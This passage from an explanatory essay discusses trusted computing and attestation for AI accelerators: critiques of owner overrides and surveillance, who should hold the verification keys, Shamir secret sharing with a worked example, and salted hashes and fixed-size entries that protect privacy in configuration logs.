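Critics objected to trusted computing long before it was applied to AI accelerators. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), arguing that it would make a computer obey software and media companies instead of its owner. In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, focused on attestation. If a website can demand a signed report of a visitor's software, its operator can refuse anyone who uses a program the operator doesn't like.

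Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it sign a report describing any software the owner chose. The report would still expose changes made by a hacker, but other companies couldn't use it against the owner.

An override would make attestation useless for inspections, because the server's owner could run firmware C and have the accelerators report firmware B. The reply to Schoen is that a website visitor has little power to negotiate, while an AI company may have accepted inspections in return for a licence or a supply of chips. Attestation also only reports what the owner installed, and a separate rule sets the consequences.

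That reply is weaker for small companies and universities that buy the same hardware and have no say in the rules. Lawmakers could limit the duty to large installations. They could also let owners add their own firmware to the list of reference values after a review, so that approved firmware doesn't have to come from the manufacturer.

### Is it surveillance?

In 1999 privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called for a boycott of Intel because its Pentium III processor had a serial number that software could read. They feared that websites would use the number to track people across the internet. Intel later dropped the serial number.

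Permanent device keys raise the same concern, and the TPM's designers responded with direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. Such a proof could work for a cloud customer but not for an inspector, because the June repair makes sense only if the old and new boards have separate identities.

The privacy risk to people is smaller in a data centre than on a home computer, but AI logs can contain job applications or private conversations, and a repair record names the technician. A graph of a company's GPU use could also show competitors when the company is training a new model. Nvidia says its agent collects only data about the machine. It also uses anonymous fault data from all its customers to help predict failures, which goes beyond each customer's own monitoring.

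A configuration history needs hashes, device identities and dates, but it can leave out the text of conversations. Collecting less data protects privacy better than promising to keep all of it secret.

### Who should hold the keys?

With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, publishes the reference values, checks the measurements and signs the reports. It also sells to the companies it checks. An outsider might therefore want a second opinion, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the count may be accurate, but a regulator can't base a finding on the seller's word.

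Different parties could hold the keys instead. The attestation key should stay inside the chip, and an independent laboratory could sign the verdicts. Nvidia would then supply only certificates and reference values.

Somebody also has to be able to read the log. If only the owner can, the owner may claim to have lost an embarrassing entry. If the regulator can read everything, the owner has to trust every official with its secrets. One solution is to encrypt a copy of the log, store it outside the owner's control, and divide the decryption key among three parties so that any two can recover it together.

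Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The owner picks a random slope, here 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The owner receives the point (1, 11), the regulator (2, 15) and the laboratory (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

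The regulator couldn't read the log alone, but it could do so over the owner's objection if the laboratory agreed. An owner facing a false accusation could also open the log with the laboratory's help. Nvidia's warning about the Clipper Chip still applies in part, since thieves could try to steal the shares. They would need two, which would let them read the records but not control the server.

### Proving one fact without showing the rest

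An owner often needs to reveal only one entry, such as the April firmware update. With the history tree described earlier, the owner can show that entry and a few hashes while keeping the other entries hidden.

However, the hash of a short, predictable entry is easy to guess. Suppose a competitor has the hash of the entry "6 July: accelerators 1–8, firmware B to C" and knows the format. With 50 published firmware versions and 31 days in July, there are 50 × 50 × 31 = 77,500 possible entries, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second. To prevent this, the logger should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it:

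entry hash = H(random number ‖ entry)

The owner reveals the random number only to people who are allowed to read the entry. The logger can also hash each field separately and combine the results, so the owner could show the firmware version and the date without revealing the reason for the update.

Many readers don't need to see any log entries. A customer may only want to know whether the server ran approved firmware throughout the summer. The laboratory could read the records and sign the statement "approved firmware on all eight accelerators from 1 March to 1 September, except 6–10 July". This takes little work, but the customer has to trust the laboratory. A zero-knowledge proof could show that every logged version was on an approved list without revealing which versions they were. For a few entries a month, the proof would need far less computation than the proofs about model training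 described earlier, but it couldn't show that the log was complete.

The timing of entries can also reveal an owner's activity. If the log grows only when something changes, anyone who watches its size will notice a busy week, perhaps just before a product launch. The daily entries suggested earlier for detecting gaps would hide the difference between quiet and busy days if the logger combined each day's changes into one entry of fixed length and added it at midnight. But an entry that must be in the log before new firmware loads can't wait until midnight, so an owner who follows that rule will still reveal when it updates its firmware.
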